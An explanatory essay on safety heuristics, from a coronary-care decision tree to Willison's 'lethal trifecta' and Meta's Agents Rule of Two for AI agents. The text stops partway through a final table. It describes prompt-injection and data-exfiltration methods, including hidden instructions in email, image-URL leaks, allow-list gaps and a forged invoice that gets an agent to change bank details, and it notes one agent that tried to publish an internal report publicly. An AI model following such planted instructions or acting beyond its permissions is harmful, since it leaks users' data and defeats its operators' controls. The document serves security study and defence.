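# When memorable safety heuristics help and when they mislead

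## What a safety heuristic is and how to test one

A safety heuristic is a short rule, triad or slogan that people can use to decide what to do or look for without fully analysing the danger. One example is "Never run a petrol generator indoors". A householder in a power cut can follow it without knowing that the engine gives off carbon monoxide, which has no smell, or how fast the gas builds up in a closed garage. Surgeons, nuclear operators and network engineers have worked with such rules for decades. People who build and secure AI systems now have their own, such as keeping a person in the loop or never connecting a system to the internet. Short rules are easy to teach and to remember under stress, but they leave out things that sometimes matter more than the rule itself.

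A generator can hurt people in several ways. Its fumes can fill a room if it runs indoors or drift through an open window if it runs on a porch, and petrol poured in while the engine is hot can catch fire. The *coverage* of a rule or list is the share of the real danger, measured by likelihood and harm, that it names. If indoor fumes account for most generator deaths, a slogan that warns only against running one indoors has high coverage even though it omits most of the ways to get hurt.

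A *blind spot* is a danger that people notice less because a rule or list directs their attention elsewhere. The open window is a blind spot if the householder stops thinking about fumes once she has carried the machine outside. If she would have overlooked the window even without the rule, the rule has failed to help her but has done no harm.

Every rule also has a *premise*, a fact that must be true for the rule to be safe to follow. People often leave it unstated. Here the premise is that fumes thin out in the open air before anyone breathes them. That may be false under a bedroom window, so the householder can follow the rule exactly and still poison her family.

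A *checklist* is a written list of items that someone confirms or considers, one by one, at a set moment. A hire firm could tape one to the generator with three items: outdoors, away from windows, and engine cold before refuelling. This checklist covers more than the slogan, but it takes longer to use and someone has to consult it at the right time. It can also create blind spots of its own, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

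### AI agents and prompt injection

An *AI agent* is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that uses tools such as email, files or a browser to carry out tasks in several steps. If you ask a plain chatbot about a refund, it gives you advice. An agent may search your inbox for the receipt, open the shop's website, fill in the form and email a confirmation, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one.

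An AI agent reads a great deal of text that its user did not write. The user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot dependably tell which instructions came from its user. *Prompt injection* occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The user doesn't see the instruction, but the agent may follow it and forward the statement. Security engineers use the term *exfiltration* for moving data out of a system to someone who should not have it.

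In response to this attack, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the "lethal trifecta", a short rule about which capabilities an agent should not combine. The poisoned email is a different sort of danger from the open window because someone planned it, and a rule that works well against bad luck can work poorly against a deliberate attack.

### The case for simple rules

Psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that "fast and frugal" heuristics can match or beat complex models. In *The power of simplicity*, Raab and Gigerenzer (2015) break a heuristic into rules for where to look, when to stop looking and how to decide. They add that a heuristic's accuracy depends on the setting in which people use it.

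*Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2009) describes a rule for when to give macrolides to children with pneumonia. Doctors want to use these antibiotics sparingly because bacteria grow resistant to them. The rule is to prescribe one only if the child is older than three and has had a fever for more than two days. It picked out 72% of the cases at high risk of the bacterium for which macrolides remain the drug of choice. A statistical scoring system, in which the doctor looks up points in a table and adds them, picked out 75%.

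The best-known case comes from a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan. Doctors there had to decide whether to send patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit, where beds are scarce and expensive, or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In 1984 and 1985 they sent 97 of 108 such patients (90%) to the unit, though only 24 had had a heart attack. Wegwarth and colleagues attribute this to fear of lawsuits, because doctors are sued for doing too little and hardly ever for doing too much.

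Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, describe an attempt to fix this with a statistical tool, the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. Its developers had considered 57 variables and kept the seven that best predicted too little blood reaching the heart muscle. A formula turns those seven yes-or-no findings into a probability. For a year, the hospital's residents (doctors in training) had a table of the results on a laminated pocket card in alternate weeks. They sent patients to the unit at about the same rate with the card (17 of 30, or 57%) as without it (31 of 59, or 53%).

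Both figures were surprisingly far below 90%. Green and Mehr checked the records and found that the drop had come before the trial began, after Green described the instrument at a small departmental conference in November 1987. The rate was already 56% in the first half of 1988, and it was 64% in the six months after the trial, when the residents no longer had the cards. The residents had become better at recognising who did not need the unit, and they were not missing more heart attacks as a result of the lower rate. In interviews afterwards they could not recall the probabilities on the card, but they could name the factors behind them.

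So perhaps knowing where to look was enough. To see whether that was plausible, Green and Mehr scored two very crude rules on the same problem. One rule counts how many of the seven factors are present and sends anyone with more than two to the unit. The other has become famous as a "fast and frugal tree":

1. Does the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, show a certain change (in its "ST segment")? If so, the patient goes to the unit.
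2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient gets an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, is any one of the other factors present? If so, the unit; otherwise an ordinary bed.

Both rules did as well as the full instrument, and as well as the residents who had heard the talk.

Later accounts claim more for the tree than the 1997 paper supports. Wegwarth and colleagues write that it was more accurate than both the doctors and the instrument, and Raab and Gigerenzer repeat the claim, but Green and Mehr reported that it tied with the instrument. The tree clearly beat only the doctors of 1984 and 1985, before anyone had told them which signs mattered. Its performance was also calculated after the fact, since no doctor in the study used it to place a patient, and the whole data set included only 59 heart attacks. Green and Mehr could not rule out other explanations for the drop in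 admissions, such as doctors behaving differently when they think someone will review their work. In an editorial in the same issue, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) doubted that the intervention had been so simple, because the residents had also received months of informal feedback.

A tie is still impressive, because three questions that anyone can memorise did as well as a card with some 50 probabilities on it. The usual explanation is overfitting. A model with many adjustable parts can match its original patients very closely, partly by fitting quirks that the next hospital's patients don't share. A simpler rule is less able to fit those quirks. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that an instrument from New England might lose its advantage in Seattle for this reason, though they accept that a rule can also use too little information. Short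 rules can also perform worse in new places. One for emergency patients who had fainted caught 98% of the serious cases in past records, but 74% in a later test on new patients elsewhere.

Doctors can also combine a rule with their own judgement. In *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients*, Goldman and colleagues (1982) tried a flow chart with nine clinical factors on 468 new patients at a second hospital. The chart alone did about as well as the physicians. Combining the chart with the physicians' judgement caught as many heart attacks and raised the share of patients without heart attacks who were correctly kept out of intensive care from 67% to 77%. However, doctors may not act on such a chart. Hagen notes that a later version of the protocol did not significantly change admissions when researchers tried it in practice.

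### When judgement deserves trust

Before short rules replace or steer expert judgement, it helps to know how good that judgement is. Daniel Kahneman, who studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who senses that a newborn is developing an infection meets both conditions, while someone picking stocks does not. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers that expertise appears only under identifiable conditions.

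Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and did not wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients, and he could not have learned this from his results alone. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

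They accept that a fixed formula usually does at least as well as a person when cues are weak. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. But they set strict conditions for using one. The designer needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, good reason to think the list of variables is adequate, and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. They also want a person to monitor the formula, though they note that people grow passive once a formula makes the decisions.

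Chest pain meets those conditions very well, because patients arrive every week and blood tests soon show who had a heart attack. Most safety heuristics have far less evidence behind them. Severe accidents are rare and a competent data thief leaves few traces, so an engineer who goes three years without an incident can't tell whether her rule works or whether nothing has tested it. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, her gut feeling about the rule is worth little. The rule also lacks the body of similar cases that made the coronary tree credible, so the tree's record is not evidence for a slogan about AI agents that resembles it only in being short.

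### Reif's proposal

In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), L. Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer and former president of MIT, proposes a list of rules short enough to memorise, so that a welder or a senator can recognise a breach at once. This reason for keeping rules short has little to do with predictive accuracy. Reif observes that AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave that few people read. Ten people asked what an AI agent may do would probably give ten confused answers. The sample rules would leave final authority with humanity and forbid AI systems to evade oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. Reif concedes that ten sentences cannot replace technical safety work or regulation.

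Anyone can see whether a generator is indoors, but deception of users is among the hardest things to detect in an AI system. A ban on causing harm has coverage close to 100% because it names nearly every danger, and that same breadth makes it almost no help to an inspector trying to find one. This is only a minor objection to Reif's aim, which is a shared vocabulary for condemning breaches after they are discovered, though it does leave the work of discovering them to somebody else.

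### What a rule gains and costs

An invented example puts numbers on the trade. A reviewer checks software systems for dangers. Without any rule she finds 50% of them. Then she adopts a short rule that names certain dangers, and she now finds 95% of those it names. Because her attention has gone there, she finds only 20% of the rest. If *c* is the rule's coverage, the share of all danger that she finds is

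0.95*c* + 0.20(1 − *c*) = 0.20 + 0.75*c*

At 80% coverage she finds 80%, up from 50% with no rule. At 40% coverage she finds 50%, so the rule makes no difference. Below 40% she finds less than she would without it, and she may well not notice, because she is catching nearly everything she looks for.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much the rule reduces her success on dangers it doesn't name. If the rule had cut that success only from 50% to 45%, she would come out ahead at any coverage above 10%. If it had cut nothing, the rule could never hurt. Debates over whether a rule is "complete" can therefore overlook that an incomplete rule has almost no downside if it leaves the rest of her attention intact.

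Coverage has to count harm as well as frequency. Suppose the rule names 80 of every 100 dangers, but each of the other 20 does ten times as much damage. The named dangers then account for 80 of the 280 units of harm, or about 29%. With the rule, the reviewer finds 80% of the dangers, but the ones she finds account for only about 41% of the harm, a smaller share than she found without the rule.

All of this treats coverage as fixed, which is roughly right for accidents. But an attacker who knows the rule can use only dangers it does not name. Coverage against him is then zero, and the reviewer's chance of stopping him falls from 50% without the rule to 20% with it, even though the rule still covers 80% of accidents. If half the danger comes from such attackers and half from accidents, overall coverage is 40% and the rule does not improve her chances.

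Soldiers at checkpoints face this problem. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (2026) presents a fast and frugal tree that Keller and Katsikopoulos proposed for judging whether an approaching vehicle is hostile. Soldiers ask three questions in a fixed order, including how many people are inside and whether the driver slows down when ordered. A bomber who learns the questions can slow down on command and bring whatever number of passengers looks harmless, whereas a patient with chest pain cannot change an electrocardiogram to suit a doctor's tree. Trying to keep a safety slogan secret offers little protection, because an attacker can learn any rule that every employee can remember.

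An attacker often can't switch to an unnamed danger without extra effort, so the invented figures are too pessimistic in that respect. The named route may have been the easiest, and closing it may leave him with methods that take more skill, money or time. Some rules also remove a capability outright instead of directing a reviewer's attention, so their benefit doesn't depend on how well the reviewer spots dangers. A rule against attackers can therefore be worth having even with modest coverage, if the routes it leaves open are hard to use and people keep watching them.

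Four questions are worth putting to any safety heuristic:

1. What does the rule name? The answer should cover how much of the harm lies inside it, and whether an opponent can choose to stay outside.
2. What is its premise? For the generator it was that fumes disperse outdoors.
3. Who would notice if the premise failed? Carbon monoxide has no smell, so in the house with the open window the answer is nobody, unless there is an alarm.
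4. What does following it displace? Finding out takes a comparison between people who have the rule and people who don't, on the dangers that the rule leaves out.

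## The lethal trifecta: three capabilities that let an AI agent leak data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison named three capabilities that nobody should combine in one AI agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

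If an agent has all three, Willison wrote, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching its user's private data and handing it over.

An assistant that reads your inbox and answers your mail has all three capabilities. The inbox holds private data, such as bank statements and password-reset messages. It also holds untrusted content, because anyone who knows your address can write to it. And the assistant can send mail. A stranger can therefore email a request for the reset messages and receive them in the assistant's reply.

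Removing any one capability stops this theft, but each removal limits the assistant in a different way. You could take away the private data by giving the assistant a new mailbox that receives only public enquiries. A hostile message could still mislead it, but the mailbox would hold nothing worth stealing. You could take away the untrusted content by letting it read only messages you wrote yourself. Letting it read colleagues' mail as well is less safe, because an attacker may have taken over a colleague's account. Or you could take away its ability to send anything, so that it only reads the inbox and shows you a summary on the screen. A hostile message might corrupt the summary, but the reset messages would stay in the inbox.

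An email inbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so it is hard to give an agent access to one without exposing it to the other. Willison thinks the third capability, sending data out, is usually the easiest to remove.

### A name that people have to look up

Willison had already coined the term "prompt injection" for the underlying attack in September 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Both attacks work because a program combines trusted instructions with untrusted text.

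In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison says that people who hear a new term usually guess its meaning instead of looking up the definition. Many guessed that prompt injection meant typing a clever prompt into a chatbot to make it say something it shouldn't, which is a different problem called jailbreaking. Developers who made this mistake often ignored prompt injection, because they thought a chatbot that gave out a napalm recipe would embarrass its vendor but not affect them.

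So he gave the new rule a name with no obvious meaning. Anyone who hears "lethal trifecta" has to ask what the three things are, and he hoped they would search for the answer.

That seems to have only partly worked. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, credits the term to Microsoft and widens the third capability to include acting on outside services as well as communicating with them. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) credits Willison correctly and turns the rule into a filter: if an agent could both read the company database and send data outside, the filter removes the outside channel. But it describes an agent with all three capabilities as "unconditionally exploitable". Willison had claimed only a "very good chance" that an attack would work, because language models don't do the same thing every time.

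The stronger wording matters because the rule makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an outsider needs all three capabilities to steal data through an agent, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. The second is that an attacker can exploit any agent that has all three. A developer who believes only the first claim knows how to prevent the theft, but may still decide that the danger is too small to justify removing a capability.

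### Ways out that nobody had counted

Theft requires all three capabilities almost by definition, because an outsider needs something to steal, a way to put text in front of the agent and a way to get the data back. But an agent can also leak data by accident, with no hostile text involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a near miss in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

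To cut the third capability, an engineer has to know every way the agent can send data out. This is much harder than it sounds because the possibilities are, in Willison's words, "almost limitless". For example, when a program loads an image from the web, it sends the image's address to a server, and that address can contain stolen data. A link that the user clicks can carry data out the same way.

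Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, has kept a record of cases in which researchers got data out through a channel that the product's makers had trusted or overlooked:

| Reported | Product | The way out |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | A domain on the trusted list had expired, and the researchers registered it |
| September 2025 | Notion 3.0 | The search tool also accepted web addresses |
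| November 2025 | Google Antigravity | The default list of permitted sites included one that lets anyone record incoming requests |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own service was on the permitted list, and attackers can have accounts there too |
| May 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | The agent could email its own user without approval, and those emails could load outside images |
| July 2026 | Claude chat | The web tool could follow links inside pages it had already fetched |

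Security firm Check Point found another such flaw in ChatGPT. According to The Jerusalem Post, the assistant behaved as if the environment where it runs code could not send data out directly, so it neither blocked the transfer nor showed it to the user. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Have Allowed Data Exfiltration, Check Point Finds* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026.

These cases are consistent with the claim, since the agent could communicate externally in every one. The engineers believed they had removed the third capability entirely, but they had removed only most of it. Their users would have had little chance of noticing the gaps. Outside researchers went looking for them and reported each one, though Anthropic said it had already found the one in Claude chat. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals use such routes. Willison told The Economist in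 September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

The safest response is to allow as little outbound traffic as possible. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, a documentation page on isolating its coding agent, warns that any set-up with outbound network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

OpenAI applied this principle in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting for users at higher risk. It announced the setting in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began offering it on ordinary personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. These restrictions are meant to prevent data leaks, but hostile instructions can still reach the model and spoil an answer.

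OpenAI's page doesn't mention the trifecta, but Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, recognised the approach as a way to limit the third capability and approved of it. He particularly liked that fixed rules enforce the limits, because an attacker might persuade an AI model not to enforce them. He also inferred that ChatGPT without the setting is not robustly protected against a determined data thief.

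OpenAI says some risk remains, including from connected apps and "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Turning it on also removes much of what makes an agent useful. Engineers at Anthropic describe the same trade-off for coding agents. They say a sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

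### Tools that look safe one at a time

Most people who assemble an agent connect ready-made tools to it, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an AI application use tools supplied by separate programs called servers. One server might read files on your laptop, another might fetch web pages, and a third might post to Slack.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,360 of these servers, which offered 12,230 tools. They had a language model read the tools' descriptions and pick out 5,666 that might supply one of three abilities: taking in outside text, reading private data or sending data out. These abilities closely match Willison's list. The researchers then had an AI application try to use the selected tools, and human reviewers checked the logs and confirmed 1,062 risky tools on 370 servers.

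Very few servers were dangerous alone. Among the 370, 121 had only tools that take in outside text, 149 had only tools that read private data, and 89 had only tools that send data out. Seven had two kinds, and two had all three. (The published figures add up to 368, not 370.) An inspector who checked each server separately for the full trifecta would therefore reject only two of 1,360.

But users combine servers. Taking one from each of the three single-kind groups gives 121 × 149 × 89, or about 1.6 million, sets that complete the trifecta, and every server in them would pass inspection on its own. On the census figures, five servers chosen at random would together provide all three abilities about 4% of the time, and ten servers would do so about 21% of the time. Real users don't choose at random, and a typical office set-up of web access, files and email has all three from the start.

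The census probably undercounts, too, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or tokens that the researchers had trouble getting, and others didn't run reliably.

Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of three tools each, nine of which combined tools from different servers, and planted a hostile instruction in content that the first tool would fetch. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor, a programming application, set to act without asking its user. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs.

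So the rule has to apply to the whole agent, and someone, usually the user in the case of MCP, has to apply it again whenever a tool is added. Willison doesn't think it's reasonable to ask users to apply his rule this way. Software could do some of the checking. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) treats a team of agents as a graph and traces which of them a stranger's email can reach, directly or through another agent. The same check can show whether a proposed change blocks that path.

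### Does having all three mean an attacker will succeed?

Zhao and colleagues' results count against the claim that an attacker can exploit any agent with all three capabilities. One of the ten chains never leaked data. Its tools crawled web pages, read work plans and published the names of music collections, and an attacker could not easily lead the model from one to the next. The choice of model made a bigger difference. In a second experiment, the researchers tried one chain with seven models, five applications and three styles of hostile instruction. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted all 75 attempts on each, while attacks on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in nearly every combination.

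Those attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can keep revising. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, revising each attack according to how the defence responded. Some of the attackers were programs and others were people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition.

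The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence trains the model to ignore planted instructions. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a standard test set, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Of four filters that scan text for signs of an attack, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71% of the time. Together, the human competitors succeeded in every scenario they tried.

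Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filter's confidence score. An attacker who emails a malicious invoice to a company gets much less feedback, although he can often practise on his own copy of the product. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their main lesson is that passing a test does not prove a defence secure, because a different attack might still break it.

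Anthropic's August 2026 announcement contains the best result so far in which no attack succeeded. The result is for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in "auto mode", where an automated check approves or blocks each action instead of the user. Anthropic had found that human reviewers were much worse at catching dangerous commands. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable automatic reviewer.

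An Anthropic employee said on Twitter that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". This is another slight change in meaning, because Willison's rule is to remove a capability, and the agents in this test kept all of theirs. With the safeguards switched off, the latest Claude models were still tricked only 0.09% of the time, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves rather than the automated check. That is a real change from mid-2025, when Willison could write that tricking such an agent was easy.

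The test has two weaknesses. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't revise them against the systems under test, which is the sort of evaluation that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. The number 720 also overstates the variety, since there were only 72 different scenarios. If a system were vulnerable to 4% of all scenarios of this kind, a sample of 72 would include none of the vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He was particularly worried about software packages that look like an ordinary part of the job and steal data when the agent runs them.

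Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode. It succeeded in 60–80% of a handful of trials. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first presented it as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had misjudged what the files around it would do and had never obeyed an instruction planted by the attacker. So the attack doesn't overturn the result of the 720 attempts, but it shows that resisting planted instructions is only part of resisting attackers. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that Anthropic's reply pointed users to isolation and control of outbound network traffic as the real boundary, so its advice for anyone facing a serious attacker was still to limit what the agent can reach and where it can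 send data.

Other products did worse that month. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that one team got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox and another got xAI's Grok to leak users' chats. Researchers had told xAI about the Grok attack in June, but it still worked when the article appeared.

It is therefore too strong to call every agent with these three capabilities "unconditionally exploitable". Some leak data almost every time someone asks, while others withstood every attempt in a large test. But nobody can yet show that a particular agent with all three is safe from an attacker who adapts. For someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a company's payroll records, that may be reason enough to remove one of the capabilities.

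### Safety margins against an opponent

In September 2025 a leader in The Economist, *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’*, accepted Willison's account of the problem but proposed building in safety margins instead of cutting a capability. Victorian engineers could not trust the quality of their iron, so they built bridges much stronger than their calculations required. The leader argued that AI engineers should likewise accept that their models will sometimes fail, and allow for it. They could use a more capable model than the task needs, limit how many outside queries an agent takes, and limit the damage a failure can do.

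Willison liked the comparison with engineering but rejected it for security. In *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* (2025) he repeated a favourite line, that in application security 99% is a failing grade. Attackers search for a system's weakest point, unlike the river under a bridge. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who sends 300 poisoned emails has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

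The same arithmetic also partly supports The Economist's view. If the agent reads only ten messages from strangers before a person steps in, the attacker's chance of success falls to just under 10%. That is too high for a bank, but it may be tolerable for an agent that books meeting rooms. Willison himself uses safety margins when completely removing one of the three capabilities isn't practical. For coding agents that must hold passwords to cloud services, he advises using only test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft costs little. This is very close to what The Economist means by failing safely.

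Cutting a capability also fails sometimes, as the table of leaks shows. A forgotten channel lets data through until someone finds it, but an engineer can then close it permanently. By contrast, a filter that misses 1% of attacks will probably keep missing some, and the engineer may never learn which.

Some designs try to keep all three capabilities in a system without combining them in one model. Willison considers CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, one of the few credible approaches of this type. It sets the agent's plan from the user's request, so text the agent reads later can't change it. *Trident* (2026) divides the work among three models. One chooses the actions and never sees untrusted text. Another reads the untrusted text, has no permissions and can reply only by filling in a fixed form. The third writes the security policy using only trusted inputs. These designs take more work than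 connecting tools from a menu, so they do little for an ordinary user assembling an agent at home.

### Harm without a leak

The rule covers only data theft. Willison acknowledged this in his August 2025 talk, warning that hostile instructions alone may be enough to cause trouble if an agent can do damage without leaking anything. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he called this limit the one problem with the trifecta and welcomed Meta's extension, which broadens the third capability to include changing a system's state.

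An agent can cause harm without leaking data. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* describes a test on a team of agents that handles a company's invoices. The researchers sent the team a genuine-looking invoice from a supplier's usual address, with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. In 7 of 40 runs, the agent in charge changed them. No secret left the company, but the supplier's next payment would have gone to the attacker. The researchers' remedy was to replace the agent that read the mail with an ordinary program that passes on a few fixed fields. This works for invoices, but not for tasks such as summarising a customer's complaint, where the agents need the text itself.

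Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, compared two designs of a healthcare application that writes medical reports, using invented patients. In the original design, a single agent had all the data and tools. In the second, Kearns split the job among several agents, gave each only the data and tools its part required, and blocked every tool call that wasn't on an approved list. He ran the same 40 attacks against both designs with each of five small, cheap models. Half the attacks hid instructions in reference records that the system looks up, and the other half in the free-text fields of a patient's notes.

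Attackers obtained patient records seven times under the old design and never under the new one. The redesign also stopped every attack that tried to make an agent misuse a tool. It fixed seven such cases, and in six of them the model still attempted the call the attacker wanted, but the approved list blocked it. This is good evidence for removing capabilities, because the protection held even when the model followed the attacker's instructions.

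Overall, though, the success rate fell only from 31% to 10% for attacks through poisoned reference records, and from 42% to 25% for attacks through patient-data fields. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 result in the report. When attacks on that result came through the patient's notes, 23 of 30 succeeded before the redesign and 22 of 30 after. An agent that writes diagnoses needs no extra capability to write a false one. A report with the wrong diagnosis looks like any other report, so a doctor may act on it.

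Only 9 of the 73 successful attacks on the original design (about 12%) disclosed any data. This share can't be taken as the trifecta's coverage in medicine, because Kearns chose the mix of attacks himself. He also sorted them by goal after seeing the results, scored them alone, and did not try adaptive attacks on the finished design. Even so, a hospital that checked only whether its agent could leak records would have approved the new design, although most attacks that targeted the diagnosis through patients' notes still worked.

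None of these studies compared developers who knew the rule with developers who didn't, so it is unclear whether the rule makes developers more likely to overlook such attacks. They may have been just as likely to overlook them without it.

To prevent the false diagnoses, Kearns proposes having ordinary software, rather than the language model, copy the X-ray analysis program's result into the report. The software would also flag any sentence by the model that disagreed with that result. He has not yet tested this.

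## The Agents Rule of Two: allowing any two of three capabilities

Programmers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, already had a rule shaped much like the trifecta. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates it to 2019. Under this "Rule of 2", a new piece of browser code may combine no more than two of the following:

- untrustworthy inputs, such as an image from any website
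- an unsafe programming language, meaning one in which a bug can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory
- high privilege, such as the power to do anything the computer's user can do

PNG, for example, is a complicated image format, and C software that reads it has had memory bugs. A programmer can avoid the forbidden combination by writing the image reader in a safer language such as Rust, or by running the C code in a sandbox (a walled-off process with few privileges) and accepting only a plain grid of pixels from it.

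Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* explains that the security team will generally refuse to approve a change that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. Reviewers can settle most cases quickly. The rule counts C and C++ as unsafe languages and Rust and Java as safe ones. A source counts as trustworthy only if there is cryptographic proof that the data came from a company Chromium has reason to trust. Privilege is vaguer ("a relative term"), but the document gives examples of programs at both ends of the scale.

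Some cases still need an expert. Many Android functions look like safe Java but run C++ underneath, and the Chromium team counts those as unsafe. It also makes exceptions for a few heavily tested tools and admits that some existing code breaks the rule.

The rule is aimed at memory bugs. In March 2019, about 125 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs (about 96%) were obviously due to memory corruption.

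### The version for AI agents

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea to AI agents. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something, such as by editing a record or making a payment. A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context window, the text the model can see at one time. Meta presents the limit as necessary only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

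If a task requires all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

An agent may also swap one pair of properties for another partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts by browsing the web without access to anything sensitive, then loses the ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in its context and may contain a hostile instruction. If the agent could communicate again after reading the company's files, it might send them to the attacker. Meta mentions only disabling communication, but by its definition of C the agent must also lose the ability to change those internal systems. Otherwise a hostile web page could make it delete records.

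Meta works through three invented agents, restricting a different property in each:

- **A travel assistant** searches the web and holds its user's personal details, so the restriction falls on what it can do. A person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant can't visit web addresses that it has composed itself, since these could carry data out.
- **A research assistant** browses the web and fills in forms on any site, so the restriction falls on what it can see. Its browser holds none of the user's logins.
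- **A coding agent** changes a company's live systems with few interruptions, so the restriction falls on what it reads. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data, and people review anything it blocks by mistake.

The filter is the weakest of these proposals. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog commentary, points out that most code changes aren't cryptographically signed, so it is hard to establish who wrote them. Chromium asks for cryptographic proof here. mbgsec sees a bigger problem with email, where an agent would have to tell untrusted spam from private messages in the same inbox.

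The travel assistant also shows that "removing" a property can mean only restricting it. Meta classes the assistant as having A and B, yet it still books trips. Similarly, Meta suggests that an email assistant could keep A and B if it sends messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. But Meta also warns about an attack in which an agent sends phishing messages to its user's friends. Those friends would presumably be trusted recipients, so limiting who receives messages would not prevent the attack.

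### What can go wrong in each combination

Three yes-or-no properties make eight combinations, and the rule lets an agent work unsupervised in seven of them. The examples here are invented.

| Properties | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers questions from the company's own manual | It gives a wrong answer |
| Untrusted input | Summarises public web pages on screen | A hostile page plants a false claim in the summary |
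| Sensitive access | Answers staff questions from personnel files | It tells an employee a colleague's salary |
| Power to act | Posts approved notices on a public noticeboard | It posts the same notice a thousand times |
| Untrusted input and sensitive access | Reads its owner's inbox and gives advice | A forged invoice leads it to recommend paying a thief |
| Untrusted input and power to act | Browses the web and fills in forms, with no logins | A hostile page makes it send abuse to strangers |
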